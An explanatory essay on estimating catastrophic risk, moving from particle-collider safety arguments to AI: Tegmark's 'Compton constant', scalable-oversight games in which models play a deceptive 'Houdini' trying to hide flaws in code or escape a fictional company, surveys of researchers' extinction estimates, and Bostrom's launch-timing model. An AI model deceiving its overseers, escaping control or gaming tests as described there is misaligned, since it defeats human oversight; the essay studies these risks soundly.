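A collider accelerates two beams of particles almost to the speed of light and smashes them together. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, both caused public alarm. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three disasters that people feared.

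One concern was that empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough collision could then create a bubble of lower-energy space, which would expand at the speed of light and leave nothing alive. Another involved strange matter, which contains a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If a small clump of it were stable and had the right charge, it might convert every nucleus it touched until the whole Earth was strange matter. The third was that a microscopic black hole might swallow the planet.

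Physicists drew reassurance mainly from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. These have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with much more energy than any collider can produce. The Moon has survived, so such collisions can't be very dangerous.

A cosmic ray usually hits something at rest, so the debris flies on at great speed and may pass through the Earth without interacting. But two collider beams that meet head-on can leave debris almost at rest, where it could do more harm. In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues addressed this difference for strange matter by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. If those collisions produced dangerous clumps, magnetic fields would slow the clumps, which would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. They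 concluded that the risk was below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran, and the result became a key part of the collider's safety report.

RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument for its safety. If collisions destroyed planets, nobody would be left on them to notice, so every observer would see a surviving planet however often this happened. Tegmark and Bostrom closed the gap by considering when the Earth formed. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. After correcting the argument, they still put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

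The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the LHC would not destroy the Earth, each meant to help if the earlier ones failed. First, several theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have left some trapped inside the Earth, which has survived. Third, if they were both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

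Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but did not publish a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10<sup>−40</sup> in a talk at Oxford.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected in 2004 to how people had judged such figures acceptable. An accident would have killed about 6.5 billion people, so a risk at the limit of two in a billion a year amounts to an average of 13 deaths per year of operation, not counting future generations. Few laboratories would get permission for an experiment that they expected to kill 13 bystanders a year. Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable limit before an experiment, with input from experts who had no stake in it. According to Ord and colleagues, he also found mistakes in how different versions of the RHIC papers stated the probabilities, though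 these may have been misprints.

Kent's calculation uses the highest risk that the astronomical evidence allowed. The real risk may have been far lower, and physicists also had theoretical reasons to think it was zero. But anyone who presents this upper limit as enough reassurance by itself has to accept what it implies.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A safety report that puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion has really estimated the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord and colleagues, who were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, add the other possibility:

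P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the report claims a risk of one in a billion. We think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of disaster. Then

P(disaster) = (10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999) + (10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−9</sup> + 10<sup>−6</sup>,

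or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the risk in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the physicists refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. They would do much better to find a second argument that didn't share the weaknesses of the first, as Giddings and Mangano tried to do.

The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and not every flawed paper is retracted. They also note that hospital staff get 1–2% of doses wrong, despite having strong reasons to get them right. The RHIC argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance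 of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times the risk the argument was supposed to establish.

A calculation can also be correct but leave something out. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists from Los Alamos expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected what one form of lithium would contribute. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Sometimes the underlying theory is incomplete, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity helped to keep it warm.

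The hardest number to estimate is the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed. A flaw doesn't make disaster likely, because a flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues calculate how low this risk would have to be for the LHC, without claiming to know its actual value. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw were one in 10,000, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a figure, and that the safety report shouldn't settle the question.

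If the risk given a flaw were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the answer in the worked example would return to about one in a billion. The formula can't be used to determine which figure is right. It is probably most useful for getting people who are confident that an experiment is safe to say which one they believe.

Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though any argument that a dropped pencil won't destroy the world might also be flawed. Nobody can suggest how a pencil would do it, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. Colliders were different because physicists could describe ways they might cause a disaster, however speculative. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should take safety reports at face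 value, the risk in the example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the risk originally claimed.

The same problem affects a safety case for a superintelligence. Suppose a company estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a one in ten chance that its safety case is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in ten chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then about 1%. These numbers are invented, but a one in ten chance of a flaw may be optimistic for a new kind of argument about a new kind of system. A small chance of error would matter much less if the company's own estimate were already high, such as 10%.

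### A Compton constant for AI

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, now wants AI companies to calculate the risk before they build a superintelligence. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, he and three MIT students proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a superintelligence will escape human control. gcoleman86 (2026), in *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up*, reports that Tegmark puts this probability above 90% and that no AI company has published an estimate.

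Tegmark and his students studied scalable oversight, a family of methods in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. They treated supervision as a game between an overseer, called Guard, and an opponent, called Houdini, and gave each a rating like a chess player's. If Guard's rating in the game is *d* points below Houdini's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>).

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

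A model's general ability doesn't determine its rating in a particular game, so the researchers had 15 language models play four games against each other. In the first, villagers had to identify a secret killer among them. In the second, a judge had to decide which of two debaters was right. In the third, Guard looked for a flaw that Houdini had hidden in computer code. In the fourth, Guard tried to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company. For each game, the researchers worked out how a model's rating as Guard or Houdini rose with its general ability, and projected the trend to stronger models.

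They then considered a chain, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises one stronger still. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. With the number of steps that gave the best result, and a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, oversight succeeded in 51.7% of cases in the debate game, 13.5% in the villagers' game, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game. Even the debate result is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin.

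The main text of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* doesn't combine these into a single 90% chance of losing control. Tegmark's figure is close to the failure rates in the code and escape games, but it isn't a measurement of the real risk. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, whereas a misaligned system might deceive in ways nobody had asked for. A system that wins a simulated escape might also fail to escape from a real company. The researchers tested only single steps of supervision, and assumed that the steps in a chain were independent and that the trends would continue. The strongest and weakest models listed in an online summary of the paper are only 274 points apart, so a 400-point gap is beyond anything they tested.

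The paper acknowledges that its games are simple and proposes repeating the work in more realistic settings before using the results to estimate the Compton constant. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026), Tegmark says that if a completely unrestrained race to build billions of superintelligent robots goes ahead, the chance of losing control in the next few decades is "way above 50%".

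It is also unclear whether companies would use this kind of oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends measuring how reliable chains of oversight are, but warns that some of the techniques might not work on superhuman systems.

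Tegmark and his students also make a point that doesn't depend on their games. A company that builds one superintelligence will probably build another. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With one attempt a year, that chance falls to a half after about 69 years if the risk is 1% each time, and in less than seven years if it is 10%. The collider risks that physicists estimated per year also add up, but they were small enough that the total over a machine's lifetime remained tiny.

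### Where the comparison fails

Häggström sees a parallel with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but called for further research "to fully characterize these risks". As with the bomb, the people in charge went ahead. The physicists and OpenAI both acknowledged uncertainty in their reports, but the physicists had much better grounds for their conclusion.

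The physicists had well-tested theories of how radiation carries energy away and how particles behave in a collision. When they lacked a measurement, they could assume the worst value that physics allowed and calculate whether the air would burn. No comparable theory relates an AI system's training to the goals it will have, so nobody knows which quantity to make the worst assumption about, or what its worst value would be.

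Collider physicists also had evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused collisions more violent than theirs for billions of years. AI researchers have no comparable record of earlier superintelligences. The nearest natural case is the effect of humans on less intelligent animals, which is not reassuring. Physicists also did not have to worry that nitrogen would behave differently during a test or look for a way around the safety factor, as an AI might.

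*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the difference is only one of degree. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned that a launch might end in disaster. People who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the argument does not depend on an enormous harm outweighing a minuscule probability.

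That is a good reason to take the danger seriously without a reliable number. But the lack of one is as much a problem for Tegmark's 90% as for a company's assurance that its system is safe. It weakens the company's position more, because refuting the middle claim requires evidence that the risk is low. The physicists had such evidence, and Kent could still reasonably complain that nobody had asked how low the risk had to be to be acceptable.

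## How likely researchers think catastrophe is

Every figure quoted for the chance of an AI catastrophe comes from somebody's judgement, because nobody can do a calculation for a superintelligence like the one physicists could do for how quickly hot air loses energy. Surveys collect many people's judgements, while other figures are one person's overall impression. A few people split the catastrophe into steps, judge how likely each step is if the earlier ones happen, and multiply the probabilities.

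### What AI researchers answer in surveys

Since 2016, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

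The 5% is now out of date. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, gives the details. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied, or 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The median answer to the same question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

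The current median is 10%, but opinion has moved less than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many say 5% or 10% and hardly anyone says 7%. If 51 of 101 people answer 5% and the other 50 answer 10%, the median is the 51st answer in order, which is 5%. If one person then switches from 5% to 10%, the median doubles. The mean, which depends on every answer, rose by only about two percentage points.

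The spread of answers is more informative than the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. He seems right about the size of the risk, since researchers with good shared evidence probably wouldn't differ by a factor of 25. But they agree somewhat more on whether the risk is worth worrying about. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

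### How far to trust the surveys

The answers depend on the wording of the question. Grace (2022) found a median estimate of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment from AI in general, and 10% for the same outcome caused by humans failing to control AI. The second can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Different people answered the two questions, and Grace suspects that the median lies near the divide between answers of 5% and 10%.

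The wording of a question has a much larger effect on answers about dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts instead asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so it is hard to see the 56-year gap as a considered opinion. People whose answers about dates depend this much on wording probably don't have very firm views about extinction either.

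It's also unclear whom the respondents represent. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly pointed out that only 15% of those invited had answered the 2023 survey. She suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open it, but acknowledged that Grace's team had taken steps against this. The error could be large. Suppose that in 2024 only 20% of the people who ignored the invitation would have put the risk at 10% or more. The share among everyone invited would then be about 0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 20%, or 23%, and the median would fall below 10%.

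The bias could also go the other way. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. The results can depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a close variant of the 2023 question, and their mean answer was 50.5%.

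Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the survey's questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust her method is. A respondent who thinks extinction is absurd can still answer zero, but being asked about an outcome may make it seem more likely. Researchers mention extinction much less when nobody prompts them. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question.

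These results are compatible, because a researcher can think catastrophe unlikely, want precautions against it, and still worry more about other problems. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents also split almost evenly on which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

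A newer survey found more support for slowing down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. The figures match those of a survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews carried out between 1 and 9 October. In that survey, nearly 40% wanted to slow down and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more.

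Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect to be good. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 researchers at random, the margin of error on "more than half" would be about ten percentage points. The survey also began weeks after a widely reported resignation at Anthropic over the danger of extinction. Researchers in general may have changed their minds since 2024, but this survey isn't good evidence that they have.

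*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median was also 10%, and their answers varied much less than researchers' did. The models learned from human writing, including some about these surveys, so this agreement probably reflects that writing more than independent judgment.

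### Forecasters with a record

AI researchers know about AI but may be poor forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, therefore also asks superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events such as elections and wars. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, the figure in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

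The superforecasters' lower figure is not clearly the better one. They are skilled forecasters, but they did badly on some of the tournament's questions about AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025.

By 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did on at least one question, reversing the earlier order. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its current panels when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2030 as the median expert's date and 2028 as the median superforecaster's. Superforecasters may still think extinction very unlikely, but on this evidence the reason can't be that they expect slower progress than experts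 do.

### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to estimate the risk by breaking it into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he considered AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how having power would help them. He estimated the probability that each of six steps would happen by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

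| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems, and can afford to | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
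| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total of about 5% accounts for a large chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070, or that nobody has much reason to. A reader who is sure that these systems are coming, but accepts Carlsmith's judgements about danger, would leave out the first two steps and get 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

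Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating tends to give answers that are too low, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each stage and multiplied these to get about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination the next year.

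A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. People often adjust too little for this. They also avoid probabilities close to 100%, which matters a lot when there are many steps. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, while six at 95% multiply to 74%. And they may leave out routes to the same result that skip one of the steps.

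The adjustment is hard to make at Carlsmith's fifth step. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, people are evidently bad at controlling them, which makes it more likely that humanity will lose power completely. But damage on that scale would also frighten governments into acting, which makes that outcome less likely. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps doesn't show which effect is stronger.

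The same method can also produce a high chance of catastrophe. Soares argued in 2022 that catastrophe has many possible causes, while survival requires several things to go right. If it requires four, and each has a 70% chance given the others, the chance of survival is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 24%, and the chance of catastrophe is 76%. This calculation has the same weakness as Silver's, but here the low number is the chance of survival.

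Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier steps into account, so the dispute is about whether people can estimate them that way. Splitting the question into steps is still useful for finding out where two people disagree, even if it doesn't bring their estimates closer together. When Soares put his own numbers into Carlsmith's model, he got more than 77%, while Thorstad, who doubts that systems would seek so much power, got a tiny fraction of 1%.

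### What the people who quote numbers are predicting

Individual estimates get more attention than surveys, and people often compare them even when they refer to different outcomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization at 10–25%. It also quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Both statements allow for catastrophes short of extinction, and neither gives a time frame.

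Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. Earlier that year he had said that his own impression was above 50%, and that he quoted a lower number because other well-informed people were less worried. Taking other people's views into account is sensible, but it means the best-known estimates aren't independent of one another.

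A single figure for a researcher's pessimism can depend heavily on which outcome it describes. In a 2023 post, the researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people would die within ten years of someone building powerful AI at 20%. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in that period, in any way at all, at 46%.

His more recent warnings don't include probabilities but are much more urgent. In September, he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. By November, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he thought there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large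 numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this view an outlier. Even most people who fear an AI takeover think extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

Chivers was writing about the response to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave no probability, and the figure people attach to his warning came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next ten years at more than 10%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports the two men's statements separately.

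The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes to Anthropic's "AI safety researchers" an estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". The estimate was one man's and covered ten years, while only about four remain in the decade. The article below the summary gives the correct period.

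Other current and former employees gave estimates in video interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published after Coxon's resignation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found its interviewees through personal contacts and that safety researchers are over-represented. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares called everyone dying "the most likely outcome" but gave no number. LeCun, by contrast, has called extinction by AI less likely than extinction by an asteroid.

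Expert panels aren't all asked about extinction either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Those figures sound far worse than the AI Impacts survey's partly because a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. That excludes a takeover that kills nobody, which the AI Impacts survey would count as permanent disempowerment.

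Most of these figures, unlike the strong claim, are not conditional on someone building a superintelligence with present methods. Suppose a researcher thinks that doing so would end in catastrophe 95% of the time, but sees only a 10% chance that anyone will. If she expects no danger from AI otherwise, her answer to AI Impacts should be 9.5%, almost the same as the median researcher's, even though she accepts the strong claim. So the median of 10% doesn't show that researchers reject that claim. To find out whether they do, someone would have to ask them what would happen if a superintelligence were built with today's methods. In 2023 AI Impacts did ask about outcomes on the assumption that machines come to outperform people at every task, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" ones such as extinction. That question is closer to the one needed, but such machines might come from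 entirely new methods.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters have neither past cases to count, as insurers do, nor a tested theory, as physicists do. Forecasters have only their judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think anyone's judgement is good on this question.

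A forecaster's record is of limited help here, because the usual ways of scoring forecasts barely penalize errors about rare events. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If an event's true probability is *p* and someone always forecasts *q*, the error adds an average penalty of (*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>. Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01 points per question. Forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% adds only 0.000081, less than a hundredth as much, even though the forecast is ten times too high. A superforecaster could therefore have an excellent score and still put the risk of extinction at 1% when it is really 0.1%.

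Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now at the AI Now Institute, objects that people can't test such predictions. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she told Scripps News. Survival wouldn't disprove a 10% forecast of extinction, since the forecast already treats survival as more likely, and nobody could check it after an extinction. Some of the steps by which AI might cause extinction are easier to examine. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts the common story in which an AI designs a virus to kill everyone. He argues that making one requires getting every ingredient, temperature and sequence right, which is a claim other biologists can dispute.

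New evidence about the earlier steps sometimes appears. On 5 November 2026 METR published a report by four of its researchers, who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. But Anthropic redacted the most important data, and Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as wanting "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Even the full data would show only how fast ability grows, not what a superintelligence would do. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about how self-improving AI is likely to turn out.

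Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify a figure as precise as 10%. But people still have to decide whether to build a superintelligence, and either choice implies some view of the risk. A company that goes ahead acts as if the chance of catastrophe were below the level it would accept, even if it refuses to estimate that chance, just as a driver who overtakes on a blind bend acts as if the road ahead were clear.

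Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a hunch may be enough for a private decision, but a government needs reasons its citizens can examine before it restricts research. That is a strong reply to anyone who wants a ban simply because the median answer in a survey was 10%. It helps the companies less, because anyone who thinks all these numbers are worthless has more or less accepted the middle claim.

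## Weighing lives saved against lives put at risk

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that humanity is in a similar position to a patient with severe heart disease, who may choose an operation that could kill her because she will probably die soon without it. Refusing to build a superintelligence leaves people exposed to disease, ageing and everything else that kills about 170,000 of them a day. The choice therefore differs from Russian roulette, to which opponents often compare it, because anyone who refuses to play Russian roulette avoids the danger. If an aligned superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, people would die without it who could have been saved, and Bostrom wants to include those deaths when weighing the risks.

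His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. The average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If launching kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

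(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If the risk of death is 97%, a person has a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years. Her remaining life expectancy is then 42 years, two more than the 40 she has now.

The limit is so high because 1,400 years is so long. If success gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> be the yearly death rates before and after success, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> the quality of a year of life before and after. The average person then has 1/*m*<sub>0</sub> years left without a launch and 1/*m*<sub>1</sub> after a successful one, so launching is worthwhile if

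*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub> *m*<sub>0</sub>).

If life after success were twice as good as it is now, the 33% limit would rise to 67%.

In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told a reader that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable", because the calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise. It leaves out who gets the extra years, how much people dislike gambling with their lives, and the option of waiting. It also gives a year of life in the 31st century the same value as next year. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, one of the rates Bostrom considers, his model gives a limit of about 44%.

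### Waiting for a better surgeon

The patient could also postpone her operation, hoping surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research steadily lowers the probability *p* that launching kills everyone. But people keep dying during the delay, and they don't benefit if a later launch succeeds.

To find the best moment, compare launching now with waiting slightly longer. Launching now gives the average person (1 − *p*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> more years. Let *s* be the rate at which *p* falls. Over a short delay, each year of waiting gives her one ordinary year of life and raises the chance of success by *sp*, which is worth *sp*/*m*<sub>1</sub> years. It also brings a chance *m*<sub>0</sub> of dying first and losing the (1 − *p*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> years. So waiting pays as long as

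1 + *sp*/*m*<sub>1</sub> > *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *s*).

People should wait until the risk has fallen to the level on the right and then launch. If safety research makes no progress, *s* is zero and that level is 1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>, the same 97% as before.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its value each year. Then *m*<sub>0</sub> is 0.025, *m*<sub>1</sub> is about 0.0007, and *s* is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to 0.0243/0.130, or 18.6%. That takes ln(0.50/0.186)/0.105, or 9.4 years, which matches the figure in Bostrom's table.

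An immediate launch would give each person a 50% chance of reaching the long life. If everyone waits 9.4 years, 79% of today's people are still alive and the launch succeeds 81% of the time, so the chance is 64%. After 30 years, the launch succeeds 98% of the time, but only 47% of today's people are still alive, so the chance falls to 46%.

The best wait depends heavily on how fast safety research goes:

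| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait, if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The slower the safety progress, the more risk it makes sense to accept, because waiting achieves less. If progress is very slow, people should launch at once even with a 50% chance of dying. Long waits are best when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 31 years. The table in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14 years, a mistake that a reader found by redoing the calculation.

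Bostrom's refinements change the 9.4-year figure only moderately. It becomes 11.3 years if people discount the future at 3% a year, 6.7 if life after success is also twice as good, and 8.4 if people also care less about each extra year as their lives get longer. The starting risk and the rate at which it falls matter much more, and nobody has measured either. The risk might not fall at all, since later systems will probably be more capable as well as better understood.

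### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a superintelligence exists. Until then, researchers have to practise on weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. Once they have the real system, they can study it directly, perhaps with its help, before they let it act in the world. He expects progress to be very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and then slower as the easier problems run out. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing before using it widely.

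The threshold formula shows why his pauses are short. Suppose the risk that everyone dies is 50% when the system is ready. Researchers halve it in three months and halve it again over the next year, but after that they can lower it by only 10% a year. Waiting is clearly worthwhile while progress is fast. After 15 months the risk is still 12.5%, but at the slower pace waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 19%, so they should launch.

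If the best safety research can happen only once the system exists, it may also make sense to build it sooner. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best launch date is earlier than the one we would reach if nobody tried to change it.

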